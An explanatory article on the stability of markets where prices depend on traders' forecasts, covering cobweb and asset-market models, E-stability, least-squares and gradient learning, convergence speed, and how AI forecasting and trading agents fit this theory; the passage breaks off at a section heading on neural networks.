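# Stability of markets populated by learning AI agents

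## What is a market that reacts to its own beliefs?

In many markets, today's price depends partly on what people expected it to be. Farmers who expect a high wheat price plant more wheat, and the bigger harvest lowers the price. Investors who expect a share to rise buy it, which helps push its price up. Economists call this effect expectations feedback.

Feedback complicates learning because earlier forecasts, perhaps the learner's own, helped determine the past prices that a person or program learns from. As agents keep revising their forecasts from this data, the price may settle at a sensible level, keep swinging, or settle at the wrong level. Economists developed much of the theory from the 1980s onward to describe human firms and investors. It applies equally to software, and AI programs now make some of the forecasts, trades and price changes in real markets.

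### The price equation

Most of the theory starts from one line:

price = constant + α × average forecast + noise

The average forecast is the mean of all traders' forecasts of this period's price, made one period earlier. The noise is a random shock that averages zero. The feedback slope α (alpha) is how far the realised price moves when the average forecast rises by one unit. Higher forecasts raise the price if α is positive and lower it if α is negative.

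Crops give the negative case. Suppose that buyers want A − d × price units of wheat, so that d measures how quickly they drop out as wheat gets dearer. Farmers must plant before they know the price, and they bring s × forecast units to market. The price that sells the whole harvest solves A − d × price = s × forecast, which gives

price = A/d − (s/d) × forecast

The slope is −s/d, so it is steep when farmers respond strongly to the price they expect and buyers respond weakly to the price they see. This is the cobweb model, which *Adaptive Learning in Macroeconomics* (Evans and McGough, 2020) uses to introduce the theory of learning. Economists first applied the model to farm goods such as pigs and corn, and later to job markets.

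Speculative assets have positive feedback, because buyers offer more today when they expect a higher price later. A buyer offers the expected resale price plus the dividend, discounted at the interest rate r on savings. Evans (2021), in *Theories of Learning and Economic Policy*, writes the price as the dividend plus a discount factor times the expected next price. The discount factor, 1/(1 + r), is the feedback slope, and it is always a little below one. If interest is 5 percent a year and the market opens on about 250 days, the slope from one day to the next is roughly 0.9998, so slopes very close to one are ordinary for assets that investors trade every day.

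### Two example markets

One pair of markets shows the difference that the sign makes. Heemeijer, Hommes and colleagues (2004), in *Forming Price Expectations in Positive and Negative Feedback Systems*, designed it for an experiment at the University of Amsterdam, which they later published as *Price stability and volatility in markets with positive and negative expectations feedback* (2009). Each market had six forecasters, who predicted the next price 50 times in a row. The prices followed these rules:

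asset market: price = (20/21) × (average forecast + 3) + noise

crop market: price = (20/21) × (123 − average forecast) + noise

The slopes are +20/21 and −20/21, or about 0.95 in absolute value. The noise is normally distributed with a standard deviation of half a unit.

The 20/21 in the asset market comes from interest of 5 percent per period, since 1/1.05 is 20/21. The 3 is a dividend of 4, less 1 that traders require for the risk of holding the shares. In the crop market, 123 is the quantity buyers would take at a price of zero, d is 21/20 and s is 1. Both markets have a market maker, a dealer who raises the price when demand exceeds supply and lowers it when demand falls short. The designers set the dealer's speed of adjustment so that yesterday's price cancels out of the equation and only the forecasts remain. They chose this design because, in earlier Amsterdam experiments, the asset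 forecasters had to look two periods ahead and the crop forecasters only one, so nobody could tell whether the sign of the feedback or the longer horizon had caused the different results.

Ignoring noise, the equilibrium is the price p that results when everybody forecasts p. In the asset market, p = (20/21) × (p + 3), so 21p = 20p + 60 and p = 60. In the crop market, p = (20/21) × (123 − p), so 41p = 2,460 and p is again 60. For the asset, 60 is also the fundamental price, the one its payouts justify, because an income of 3 per period for ever, at 5 percent interest, is worth 3/0.05 = 60.

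Away from 60 the two markets behave very differently.

| Average forecast | Price in the asset market (slope +20/21) | Price in the crop market (slope −20/21) |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50.48 | 69.52 |
| 60 | 60.00 | 60.00 |
| 70 | 69.52 | 50.48 |

If everyone in the asset market forecasts 70, the price is 69.52. The forecasts are ten units from the fundamental price but miss the realised price by less than half a unit, which is about the size of the noise. In the crop market the same forecast misses by nearly twenty. *Can Generative AI agents behave like humans?* (del Rio-Chanona, Pangallo and Hommes, 2025), a later study of the same two markets with language models as the forecasters, reproduces the original experiment's payment rule. A perfect forecast earns 1,300 points, and the payment falls with the square of the error, reaching zero at an error of seven. Under that rule, a group that forecasts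 70 earns more than 99 percent of the maximum in the asset market and nothing in the crop market. Positive feedback thus gives a learner very little reason to abandon a shared mistake.

The size of the slope matters too. If all six forecasters simply repeat the last price, the gap to 60 shrinks by one twenty-first each period in both markets, so half of it remains after about 14 periods. The price moves smoothly towards 60 in the asset market and jumps from one side of 60 to the other in the crop market. The designers wanted a slope below one in size, so that even this crude habit would lead to 60, but close enough to one for convergence to be slow and visible. Since the habit is equally slow in both markets, any difference in speed must come from how the forecasters actually learn. The difference was large, with people in the crop market mostly near 60 within ten periods, while prices in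 the asset market tended to drift slowly around it.

### Why a correct forecast depends on the other forecasts

A rational expectations equilibrium is a state in which forecasts are correct on average, given the prices they produce. In both example markets, everybody then forecasts 60 and the price is 60 plus noise. For any slope α other than one, the equilibrium price is the constant divided by 1 − α. Evans and McGough use an equation in which the price also depends on something traders can observe, such as a change in production costs. The equilibrium is then a forecasting rule, "a plus b times the cost change", instead of a single number, and both a and b are found by dividing by 1 − α.

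A trader who knows the equilibrium can still forecast badly if other traders expect a different price. Suppose the last price was 70 and every other trader expects 70 again. A single trader, too small to move the market, has worked out that the equilibrium is 60. If that trader forecasts 60, the forecast will be wrong by nearly ten units in either market, because the next price will be 69.52 in one and 50.48 in the other. Evans and McGough make this point with a firm whose competitors all forecast the last price. The firm's best forecast is the constant plus α times the last price, which differs from the equilibrium forecast. In general, rational expectations are rational for a trader only if the other traders hold them too. Evans compares this to a Nash equilibrium in game theory, where nobody gains by changing only their own choice.

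One line of research asked whether perfectly rational traders, who know the true equation and know that all the others are equally rational, could reason their way to the equilibrium. Evans reports that even they sometimes cannot, depending on the structure of the market. Real traders know far less. The participants in Amsterdam, for example, never saw the demand and supply curves. Evans and McGough therefore model agents as about as clever as economists, who also do not know the true equation but estimate one from data and revise it as more data arrives. Economists use a test called E-stability to check whether such revision pulls beliefs back to the equilibrium.

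### Four kinds of learner

Some forecasters do not learn in this sense because they follow a fixed rule, such as predicting the last price again, or the last price plus part of its latest change. They start learning when they adjust the rule or replace it based on how well it has performed.

The standard learning agent in economics is the regression forecaster. It has a formula for the price, called its perceived law of motion, with unknown coefficients, such as "price = a + b × cost". It estimates a and b by least squares, which picks the coefficients that give the smallest sum of squared errors on past data. It then forecasts the price, sees the actual price, adds it to the data and estimates again. If the formula contains only a constant, as it might in the two example markets, the forecast is the average of all past prices.

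A periodically retrained model is a machine-learning system, perhaps a neural network, that its owner fits to historical data and then uses unchanged for weeks or months. At the next fitting, the data include prices that the model's own forecasts have influenced. The model differs from the regression forecaster mainly in how often it updates. Its errors accumulate between fittings without changing it, and the next fitting adjusts for all of them at once.

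A reinforcement learner does not need to forecast. It tries an action, such as posting a price or sending an order, observes the profit, and comes to favour the actions that have earned the most. It occasionally tries other actions to see whether they earn more. Any belief about the market is implicit in its record of past profits. When its rivals are also learning, that record goes out of date, because the same price can earn a different profit once a competitor changes its behaviour.

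A language model that adapts only through its prompt, the text it receives as input, keeps the same parameters while it trades. In the experiment by del Rio-Chanona and colleagues, each of six agents received at every step the instructions, all past prices and its own past predictions. It also saw one, three or five of its earlier messages, including the reasoning in them, depending on a "memory" setting. The models were versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 that the researchers queried in March and April 2024, several generations behind today's. Any newer model that runs this way adapts by the same mechanism, so removing the history from its prompt would remove everything it had learned while trading.

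### The gain

Learners also differ in how much a new observation changes their minds. The weight that a learning rule gives to its newest forecast error is the gain, written γ (gamma). In the simplest rule,

new forecast = old forecast + γ × (latest price − old forecast)

An agent that expected a price of 50 and saw 60 raises its expectation to 51 if its gain is 0.1. If its gain is 1, it raises its expectation to 60, so it always expects the last price to repeat. Averaging all past prices is the same rule with a shrinking gain, in which the tenth price gets a weight of one tenth and the hundredth a weight of one hundredth. With a shrinking gain, the agent's expectation eventually almost stops changing, while a constant gain reduces the weight on old prices at a steady rate, so the expectation never quite settles.

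A larger gain makes beliefs follow real changes in the market faster, but also makes them respond more to noise. Evans and McGough give 0.01 to 0.05 as typical constant gains in economic models with quarterly data. At 0.05 an observation loses half its weight in a little over three years, and at 0.01 in about seventeen.

The idea also applies to AI learners, although less neatly. For a retrained model, the nearest equivalent is how much old data its owner keeps in the training set. A reinforcement learner usually has an explicit learning rate, which plays the same role in its estimates of profit. Nobody sets a gain for a language model that adapts through its prompt, so researchers have to infer it from behaviour. del Rio-Chanona and colleagues do this by measuring how strongly each agent's forecasts depend on the last price, the agent's own previous forecast and the most recent price change.

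### AI agents in today's markets

In wholesale finance, AI mostly informs trades rather than making them. *AI in Trading* (FMSB, 2026), a review by an industry standards body, found that AI is most commonly used to supply inputs, such as price forecasts, to conventional trading systems under human supervision, and that firms were not known to trade directly with generative AI. *Agents of change* (Breeden, 2026), a Bank of England speech that relies on the same review, added that this could change quickly. By November, *AI Adoption Accelerates in Capital Markets, but Autonomy Remains Limited* (Lyudvig, 2026) reported that nearly half of surveyed firms had generative AI in production, while the traders in *Agentic traders ‘a long way off’, say their human counterparts* (St. Clair, 2026) expected to keep their jobs for a while. Even when a human approves every order, a forecast that changes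 those orders can move the price and so create feedback. Automation is further along in consumer pricing. *This time it's personal* (Lombardelli and Patel, 2026) found that 21 percent of UK firms in a survey of consumer-facing sectors use algorithms, some of them AI, to adjust prices to demand, capacity or competitors, and that 31 percent expect to within a year. *What machines taking over pricing means for central banks* (Savagar, Tanaka and Tripathy, 2026) cites evidence that the average US retail price now stays fixed for about half as long as a decade ago. The most autonomous agents belong to small investors. In late September the US broker Robinhood began offering all of its roughly 29 million customers trading agents that run on OpenAI and Anthropic models. *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions* (Roberts, 2026) reported that more than 150,000 customers had already opened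 accounts for agents through an earlier, more technical version, and that agents were transacting on the platform nearly 30 million times a day. Customers approve each order by default but can choose to let the agent trade alone, according to *Robinhood Lets AI Agents Trade Without Customer Sign-Off* (PYMNTS, 2026).

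## When does learning from past prices lead to equilibrium?

Suppose that everyone in the asset market, where the slope is +20/21, has averaged past prices and forecasts 70. These forecasts produce an average price of 69.52, so averaging in new prices lowers the forecasts slightly, towards the equilibrium of 60. If the slope were 1.4, the same error would produce prices even further from equilibrium than the forecasts, and learning from those prices would increase the error. E-stability distinguishes these cases. An equilibrium is E-stable if beliefs that start slightly away from it return to it when they adjust slowly towards the process that prices actually follow.

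### From beliefs to prices and back

Evans and McGough derive the condition for the crop market, but the steps are the same for any slope. Start with the simplest perceived law of motion, in which agents believe that the price is a constant plus noise:

perceived law: price = a + noise

Everybody who believes this forecasts a. Putting that forecast into the price equation gives the process that prices really follow:

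actual law: price = (constant + α × a) + noise

The actual law has the same form as the perceived one, with a different number in place of a. The market therefore turns a believed average price into a true average price. Economists call this map T:

T(a) = constant + α × a

At the rational expectations equilibrium the belief reproduces itself, so T(a) = a.

Now let the belief move gradually towards the average price that it produces, at a speed proportional to the distance between the two:

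da/dτ = T(a) − a = constant − (1 − α) × a

Here τ (tau) is an abstract measure of time, which economists call notional time. The equation is easier to read in terms of the gap between the belief and the equilibrium. The gap changes at a rate of −(1 − α) times itself, so it follows

gap(τ) = gap(0) × e^(−(1 − α)τ)

The equilibrium is E-stable exactly when α is below one, because the exponent is then negative and the gap closes from any starting point. If α is above one, the gap grows.

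Both example markets pass the test. The pull on a belief of 70, measured as the distance between 70 and T(70), is 0.48 units in the asset market and 19.52 units in the crop market, so it is about 41 times as strong in the crop market.

The condition sets no lower limit on the slope. A crop market with a slope of −5, in which farmers respond to prices five times as strongly as buyers do, is still E-stable, because the belief moves only a small part of the way towards T(a) at a time. A learner that jumped the whole way would overshoot. With a slope of −1.5, for example, a belief 10 units too high would become 15 too low and then 22.5 too high. This difference between small steps and full jumps matters a great deal for algorithms that update in large steps, and Marcet and Sargent (1989) mention it in a footnote to *Convergence of Least Squares Learning Mechanisms in Self-Referential Linear Stochastic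 Models*.

The same condition applies when agents learn a forecasting rule instead of an average. If they believe that price = a + b × cost, and a unit of cost raises the price by δ (delta) before forecasts respond, the map becomes T(a, b) = (constant + αa, δ + αb). The errors in a and b both shrink at the rate 1 − α, so learning converges if α is below one.

### The convergence theorem

The differential equation describes an imaginary learner that, unlike a real regression forecaster, adjusts smoothly and never sees noise. Bray and Savin (1986), in *Rational Expectations Equilibria, Learning, and Model Specification*, asked whether real forecasters could learn rational expectations with standard econometric methods, in a market where producers must commit before they know the price. They proved that the forecasters could if α is below one. Marcet and Sargent then built a more general framework,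 which also covers the case of failure. Evans and McGough combine the results into one theorem for the single-price market:

- If α is below one, least-squares estimates converge to the equilibrium values with probability one.
- If α is above one, they converge to the equilibrium values with probability zero.

Convergence with probability one means that learners reach the equilibrium for practically every sequence of shocks that could occur. Probability zero rules out convergence even for learners that start right beside the equilibrium. QuantEcon's *Least Squares Learning in Self-Referential Models*, a lecture with computer simulations, shows a market with a constant of 1 and a slope of 1.4. Its equilibrium is −2.5. A forecast of 0 produces an average price of 1, a forecast of 1 produces 2.4, and forecasts climb further and further from the equilibrium. Traders who all started at the equilibrium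 with complete certainty would have no reason to leave, but traders who estimate it from data never converge to it.

The theorem does not cover a slope of exactly one. In that case, if the constant is not zero, the average price always differs from the forecast by that constant, so no equilibrium exists. If the constant is zero, every shared forecast is correct on average and is therefore an equilibrium.

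Marcet and Sargent also proved that agents who learn by least squares can settle only on a rational expectations equilibrium, provided that their formula contains every variable that matters. These agents can stay near a wrong price for a very long time, but they can settle on one only if their formula leaves out such a variable.

These learners are not fully rational, because they treat the relationship they estimate as fixed although their own learning keeps changing it. Marcet and Sargent call this a "continually falsified assumption". Economists nevertheless use least-squares learning to test whether an equilibrium is believable. The procedure gives agents more and more data, an economy whose structure never changes, the right variables and a suitable estimator. McCallum (2006), in *E-Stability vis-a-vis Determinacy Results*, argues that if agents cannot find an equilibrium even with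 these advantages, it is unlikely to prevail in practice. But an equilibrium that passes the test may still be out of reach for traders who lack them.

### Why a differential equation can stand in for a noisy regression

The proof uses a method called stochastic approximation, which Marcet and Sargent took from the control engineer Lennart Ljung. A forecaster that averages past prices has a gain of 1/t after the t-th price. That price is T(old belief) plus noise, so the update is

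new belief = old belief + (1/t) × [T(old belief) − old belief + noise]

The first part of the bracket, T(old belief) − old belief, is the right-hand side of the differential equation, so each update is a small step along the smooth path plus a small random error. We still need to explain why these errors do not matter in the end.

After 10,000 prices, the next one moves the belief by only a ten-thousandth of the forecast error. Over the following hundred prices, the belief hardly changes, so the pull towards T stays almost the same, while the random shocks largely cancel. The belief therefore moves mainly because of this pull, as the differential equation describes, with jitter that shrinks as more prices arrive.

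Convergence also depends on how fast the steps shrink. The steps 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on add up to infinity, so the pull towards equilibrium can move the belief any distance. The variance of the accumulated noise depends on the squares of the steps, and 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … adds up to only about 1.64, so the noise still to come shrinks towards zero as learning goes on. If the steps shrank much faster, the belief could stop short of the equilibrium. If they did not shrink, the noise would keep the belief moving forever.

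After t prices, the steps add up to roughly the natural logarithm of t, so notional time is τ ≈ ln t. One unit of notional time takes the learner from the 100th price to about the 272nd, and the next takes it to about the 739th. The learner therefore follows the path of the differential equation more and more slowly as prices accumulate.

A forecaster that uses a cost variable must also estimate how much the cost varies, because least squares depends on it. Marcet and Sargent track this second estimate with its own equation and show that, near an equilibrium, it does not affect stability, so the small equation for the beliefs is enough to determine whether the equilibrium is stable. Evans and McGough add that this shortcut works far beyond the cases the theorems cover. Simulations still agree with E-stability where the conditions for a proof fail for technical reasons.

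### Markets with several prices

An asset's price often depends on forecasts of other assets' prices. The slope α then becomes a matrix of slopes, whose entry in row i and column j is how much price i changes when the average forecast of price j rises by one unit.

Suppose a market has two shares, and each price rises by 0.6 units when its own forecast rises by one unit and by 0.3 units when the other share's forecast does. If traders forecast both prices 10 units above equilibrium, each price ends up 6 + 3 = 9 units above it. If they forecast one price 10 units too high and the other 10 units too low, the first ends up 6 − 3 = 3 units too high and the second 3 units too low. The market therefore passes on 0.9 of an error that is the same for both shares and 0.3 of one that is equal and opposite. These two numbers are the eigenvalues of the matrix of price responses, the factors by which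 the market scales errors whose proportions across the shares it leaves unchanged.

The equilibrium is E-stable if every eigenvalue has a real part below one. This condition holds here, but traders will correct relative mispricing quickly and shared mispricing slowly. If the cross effect rises from 0.3 to 0.5, the larger eigenvalue becomes 1.1. Forecasts that are 10 units too high for both shares then produce prices 11 units too high, and the equilibrium is no longer learnable. Each share's price still has a slope of 0.6 on its own forecast, so an analyst who studied either market alone would wrongly conclude that it was stable.

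The condition is on real parts because eigenvalues can be complex. This can happen when a higher forecast of the first price raises the second, but a higher forecast of the second lowers the first. Beliefs then spiral around the equilibrium. The real part determines whether they spiral in or out, and the imaginary part determines only how fast they turn.

### More than one equilibrium

If the price responds linearly to forecasts, with a slope other than one, the market has a single equilibrium. If the response is nonlinear, there may be several. Suppose the price responds strongly to moderate forecasts but barely to very low or very high ones. The graph of T(a) is then S-shaped and may cross the line T(a) = a three times. The slope of the curve at each crossing takes the role of α. It is below one at the two outer crossings, so those equilibria are E-stable, and above one at the middle crossing,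 so that equilibrium is not. Beliefs that start below the middle equilibrium tend to end at the lower one, and beliefs that start above it tend to end at the higher one.

The convergence theorem is weaker in a market with more than one equilibrium, because a run of unlucky shocks can move beliefs from one equilibrium's range into another's. To restore convergence with probability one, theorists usually add a projection facility, a rule that moves the estimates back whenever an update would take them outside a chosen region. Marcet and Sargent interpret this rule as agents ignoring observations that clash with what they already believe. Evans and McGough report that without it, the theorems guarantee convergence only with some positive probability, or with a probability close to one.

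Several stable equilibria can exist even if the price equation is linear. *Learning, convergence, and stability with multiple rational expectations equilibria* (Evans and Honkapohja, 1994) studies a price that depends on its last value and on forecasts for the current period and the next two. Agents believe that price = a + b × last price. They apply b repeatedly to forecast further ahead, so the map from the believed b to the actual one includes b squared and b cubed. As a result, up to three equilibria of this form exist. When there are three, either the middle one or both outer ones may be E-stable, depending on the parameters. Earlier work on simpler linear models had found no case of two robustly stable equilibria.

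In the same paper, Evans and Honkapohja call an equilibrium weakly E-stable if it survives small errors in the coefficients that belong to it. It is strongly E-stable if it also survives when agents include superfluous variables in their formulas, such as older prices or "sunspots", random events that matter only because people believe they do. Some sunspot equilibria in their model are weakly stable, but none is strongly stable. Superfluous inputs can therefore make an equilibrium harder to learn, which is relevant to machine-learning forecasters with far more inputs than the equilibrium requires.

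Learning can also help to choose between equilibria. Christiano (2023), in *Slow Learning and Rational Expectations*, examines a model economy in which the interest rate has fallen to zero. Under rational expectations it has two equilibria, one with severe deflation and one with a milder fall in prices. People whose initial beliefs are centred on the severe one, but somewhat uncertain, learn to reach the milder one. McCallum has a more general result for linear models. If only one equilibrium path avoids exploding, that path is E-stable, provided that learners can observe current data. If several paths avoid exploding, economists have to check each one for E-stability.

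### How long convergence takes

E-stability settles whether learning arrives, and the same number, 1 − α, sets the pace. The gap shrinks as e^(−(1 − α)τ) and notional time is about ln t, so in ordinary time

gap ≈ (a fixed number) × t^(−(1 − α))

A learner needs 2^(1/(1 − α)) times as much data to halve the gap. The table shows this for forecasters who predict the average of all past prices and all begin at 70 in markets whose equilibrium is 60. The figures leave out the noise.

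| Feedback slope | Data needed to halve the gap | Forecast after 2 prices | After 50 prices | After 1,000 prices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −20/21 (crop market) | 1.4 times as much | 59.77 | 60.00 | 60.00 |
| 0.5 | 4 times as much | 63.75 | 60.80 | 60.18 |
| 0.75 | 16 times as much | 66.56 | 63.06 | 61.45 |
| +20/21 (asset market) | 2.1 million times as much | 69.30 | 68.06 | 66.99 |

In the crop market the first price is 50.48 and the second 69.07, and their average is already almost exactly right. In the asset market the first two prices are 69.52 and 69.07, both close to the original mistaken forecast. After fifty prices, the length of the Amsterdam experiment, the forecast has lost less than a fifth of its error. It takes about 1.1 million prices, or some 4,500 years of daily trading, to fall to 65.

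Convergence is slow partly because the forecaster uses least squares. Using the last price as the forecast would halve the error in about 14 periods. Least squares gives the earliest and worst data the same weight as the newest, which is sensible if the process generating the data never changes, but a handicap if the forecaster's own learning is changing it.

Christiano, Eichenbaum and Johannsen (2024) proved in *Slow Learning* that the power rule holds for the average belief at every slope below one. They also computed how many periods learners need to close two-thirds of the initial gap. Pure least squares takes 3 periods at a slope of 0.5, 36 at 0.75, 745 at 0.85 and 1.9 billion at 0.95. Learning takes longer if people start with some confidence in their initial view. If they give that view the weight of ten observations, these figures become 83, 831, 15,804 and 36.5 billion.

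When the slope is below one half, the random error in beliefs shrinks with the square root of the number of observations, as in ordinary statistics, but Christiano and colleagues show that above one half it shrinks only as fast as the gap itself. The effects of early shocks then persist. If a shock raises the first price in the asset market by half a unit, it still raises forecasts by 0.42 after 50 prices, compared with 0.01 if there were no feedback. Two asset markets with the same fundamentals and the same kind of learner can therefore trade at different prices for a very long time because their first few shocks differed.

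In a market with several prices, the eigenvalue with the largest real part replaces α. The 2026 version of *Slow Learning* applies this to a standard model of a whole economy in which wages and prices adjust slowly. With an ordinary central bank, the eigenvalue is 0.63, and learners need about 20 quarters to close two-thirds of the gap to equilibrium. If the bank reacts twice as strongly to inflation, the eigenvalue falls to 0.18 and the wait to 4 quarters. If it barely reacts, the eigenvalue is 0.98 and the wait is extremely long. The eigenvalue can therefore change when the central bank changes its policy.

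In a real market, the distance from the threshold matters more than which side the market is on. If two markets have an equilibrium of 60, initial beliefs of 70, and slopes of 0.99 and 1.01, the theorem implies that the first converges to equilibrium and the second does not. Yet after 250 prices, or a year of daily trading, the average forecast without noise is 69.4 in the first and 70.6 in the second. Shocks of the size used in the Amsterdam experiment would easily hide that difference. A stable market this close to the threshold can therefore look unsettled over any period that matters to a trader or regulator.

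Slow convergence also undermines the usual defence of rational expectations, which is that people will learn them in the long run if their environment stays the same. *Non-Equilibrium Economics* (2026), a physicist's critique, asks whether the long run means days, years or centuries, and whether it can be short enough for the environment not to change. With slopes close to one it usually can't, because companies, laws and technologies change long before a regression forecaster has finished learning about the old ones.

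### Traders who learn from each other's information

So far every agent has had the same data. In financial markets some traders know more than others, and the rest try to work out from the price what the better-informed know. The standard model comes from the economists Sanford Grossman and Joseph Stiglitz. Informed traders have news about an asset's payoff. Uninformed traders see only the price, which reflects that news but also random changes in supply. They can look at past prices and payoffs and estimate a rule,

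expected payoff = a + b × price

A large b means that they treat a high price as very good news.

Here too beliefs alter the thing that agents are trying to learn. Suppose that the uninformed traders overestimate b. When the price rises, they read too much good news into it and sell less than they otherwise would. With fewer sellers to resist the rise, any given piece of news moves the price further. Each unit of price movement then corresponds to less news, so the true b is lower than it was. If traders' orders are proportional to the difference between the expected payoff and the price, the map is

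T(b) = c × [1 + k × (1 − b)]

where c, between zero and one, measures how reliably the informed traders' orders reveal the news in spite of the random supply, and k is the trading weight of the uninformed relative to the informed. The slope of this map is −c × k. It is always negative, so the market is E-stable whatever the values of c and k. Learning about what the price means thus works like learning in the crop market, even though the price is that of an asset.

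*E-stability and stability of adaptive learning in models of asymetric information* extends this result to markets with many traders with different information and to markets in which traders decide how much information to acquire. The equilibrium is E-stable in both, and recursive least squares, which updates the regression with each new observation, converges to it locally. A companion paper to the 1989 theorem, *Convergence of Least-Squares Learning in Environments with Hidden State Variables*, gives general conditions for convergence when agents have private information and cannot see everything that drives prices.

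Private information may still make learning slow. *How Fast Do Rational Agents Learn?* (Vives, 1993) studies fully rational traders trying to learn an unknown value that does not depend on their beliefs. Each has some private information, and their combined information determines the value exactly. Their error shrinks only with the sixth root of the number of trading rounds, so halving it takes 64 times as many rounds, compared with four times as much data in ordinary statistics. As the record of past prices becomes more informative, traders rely less on their private information, so each new price adds less to the record. Christiano and colleagues quote Vives's remark that in a changing world "'slow' convergence may mean no convergence", which applies to both kinds of delay.

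### Forecasting with a model that leaves something out

The theorem assumes that the agents' formula includes every variable that affects the price, but real forecasters' formulas rarely do. Evans and McGough show what happens in a crop market if farmers omit one of two relevant costs from their formula.

Suppose that the costs are fertiliser and fuel, and that the farmers know both when they plant. Measure each as a deviation from its average, and let a one-unit rise in either raise the price by one unit before forecasts respond. The two tend to move together: when fertiliser is one unit dearer, fuel is on average half a unit dearer. The farmers' regression includes only fertiliser:

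perceived law: price = a + b × fertiliser + noise

actual law: price = constant + αa + (1 + αb) × fertiliser + fuel + noise

The actual law now contains a term that the farmers' formula has no room for, so no choice of a and b can reproduce it. Least squares finds the best substitute. Because fuel tends to move with fertiliser, the regression credits fertiliser with half of fuel's effect, and the map for the coefficient becomes

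T(b) = 1 + 0.5 + αb

The map has a resting point at b = 1.5/(1 − α), which is about 0.77 for the crop market's slope of −20/21. Under rational expectations, the coefficient on fertiliser would be about 0.51. The resting point is a restricted perceptions equilibrium, a state in which agents use the best version of a forecasting model that is wrong. Because αb enters the map as before, the resting point is again E-stable if and only if α is below one.

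Farmers in this position have no easy way to discover their mistake. Their forecast errors equal fuel minus half of fertiliser, plus noise. They average zero and are uncorrelated with fertiliser, the only variable in the regression, so the usual check of the residuals against it shows no problem. More data makes the farmers more confident of 0.77. Only someone who compares the errors with fuel prices will see the pattern, and can then forecast better than everyone else.

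The omission also changes how the price behaves. Farmers who understood fuel costs would expect a higher price when fuel was expensive and plant more, offsetting about half of the rise. Since they ignore fuel costs, the price rises by the full unit. The distortion is much larger in a market with positive feedback. If the two costs are replaced with two indicators of a company's income and the slope is +20/21, the share price under rational expectations responds to each indicator by 21 units, because expectations amplify all news. If traders watch only the first indicator, the price responds to it by 31 units and to the second by just one. A population of forecasting programs trained on the same incomplete data could settle in such a state, with prices overreacting to what the data contains and barely responding to the rest, without any instability.

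The farmers' formula can also have the wrong shape, such as a straight line when demand and supply are curved. Their resting point is then again a restricted perceptions equilibrium. Evans and McGough report that if demand slopes down, supply slopes up, and cost shocks are small enough, there is only one such equilibrium and learners converge to it.

In models with many different households, prices depend on how wealth is distributed across all of them, which is more than any household could track. *The Trouble with Rational Expectations in Heterogeneous Agent Models* (2025) discusses letting households learn about prices directly, using least squares. This makes forecasting manageable, but it may lead to a restricted perceptions equilibrium, and convergence is guaranteed only as the amount of data goes to infinity.

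## Does the condition hold for other algorithms and for mixed populations?

The convergence theorem assumes that all agents run the same least-squares regression. Most AI systems learn in other ways. Neural networks learn by gradient descent, reinforcement learners shift towards actions that have earned high rewards, and a real market contains several kinds of learner at once. These differences make some beliefs adjust faster than others, and an equilibrium that is E-stable when all beliefs adjust at the same speed may then be unstable.

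### Gradient learning

Gradient descent moves each coefficient in the direction that would have made the latest squared error smaller. Take a forecaster who believes that price = a + b × cost, with the cost measured from its average. The gradient rule for b is

new b = old b + γ × cost × forecast error

Least squares has one more ingredient:

new b = old b + γ × (cost ÷ variance of cost) × forecast error

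A gradient learner does not estimate the variance, which saves computation but ignores some information. If the forecasting formula contains only a constant, there is no variance to divide by, so gradient learning and least squares are the same. In the asset and crop markets, a gradient learner that forecasts with a constant therefore behaves exactly like a learner that averages past prices.

When the formula does include a cost, the average gradient step is the variance of the cost times T(b) − b, where T is the map from believed to actual coefficients. The error in b then shrinks at rate variance × (1 − α) instead of 1 − α. The variance is positive, so learning still converges if α is below one. *Learning Stability in Economies with Heterogenous Agents* (Honkapohja and Mitra, 2004) notes that this holds generally for markets like the crop market, where the price depends only on forecasts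 of the current price.

However, the speed of learning now depends on the units used to measure cost. If the cost in the crop market has a variance of one quarter, a gradient learner needs 4.1 times as much data to halve its error in b, while least squares needs 1.4 times as much. Measuring the same cost in units half the size doubles its values and quadruples its variance, which makes the two rules equally fast.

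### An E-stable equilibrium that gradient learners never reach

In some markets the units determine whether learning converges at all. This can happen when an error in one coefficient spills over into another. Suppose that the price depends on forecasts of the next price, with a slope of −5, and that traders forecast with two indicators, X and Y, which help to predict each other:

next X = −0.3 × X − 0.3 × Y + shock

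next Y = 0.3 × X + 0.1 × Y + shock

X and Y are uncorrelated within a period. According to the price equation, if traders overestimate the coefficient on X by 1, the actual coefficients on X and Y both end up 1.5 too high. If they overestimate the coefficient on Y by 1, the actual coefficient on X ends up 1.5 too low and the one on Y 0.5 too low.

An error in X's coefficient would therefore grow by itself, because 1.5 is more than one. It dies out under least squares only because it spreads to Y's coefficient, and an error there pushes X's coefficient back. Both coefficients move at the same speed and the errors spiral in towards zero, so the equilibrium is E-stable.

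Gradient learners adjust each coefficient at a speed proportional to the variance of its indicator. If X has a variance of 4 and Y a variance of 1, X's coefficient moves four times as fast as Y's, the correction comes too late, and the errors spiral outwards. This happens whenever X's variance is more than three times Y's. Expressing X in units twice as large would cut its variance to 1, and the same traders in the same market would then converge.

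Honkapohja and Mitra credit Barucci and Landi (1997) with first noticing that gradient learning can fail in this way. They credit Chryssi Giannitsarou with an economic example, in *E-stability Does Not Imply Learnability* (2005). An economist who uses E-stability to predict where a population will end up therefore also assumes something about the population's learning algorithm.

One remedy is to transform the inputs so that they are uncorrelated and each has a variance of one. Honkapohja and Mitra prove that gradient learners then converge exactly when the equilibrium is E-stable. Machine-learning engineers often rescale inputs to a variance of one, but this does not remove the correlations.

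The failure also requires strong feedback. If the statistical properties of a combination of indicators stay the same over time, its covariance with its own next value cannot exceed its variance in magnitude. So gradient learners converge, whatever units are used, if the slope on the next price is between −1 and 1 and the indicators come from outside the market. An ordinary share meets the slope condition because its slope is a discount factor just below one. But trading programs usually include past prices among their inputs, and the argument does not cover those.

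Christev and Slobodyan (2013), in *Learnability of E–Stable Equilibria*, proposed using the speed of least-squares convergence to tell which E-stable equilibria are robust. They found that equilibria to which least-squares learners converge quickly are also learnable by gradient algorithms, while those with slow convergence may not be. In their example, a central bank commits to a policy plan in advance, and the resulting equilibrium can be E-stable but not learnable by gradient algorithms if least squares converges to it slowly. This makes sense because slow convergence means that the forces pulling beliefs back to equilibrium barely outweigh those pushing them away, so a modest change in the relative speeds at which beliefs adjust can reverse the balance. Fast convergence is evidence that an equilibrium is robust, but it doesn't guarantee that gradient learners will reach it under every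 choice of units, since changing the units alters their path but not the speed of least squares.

### Neural networks as forecasters

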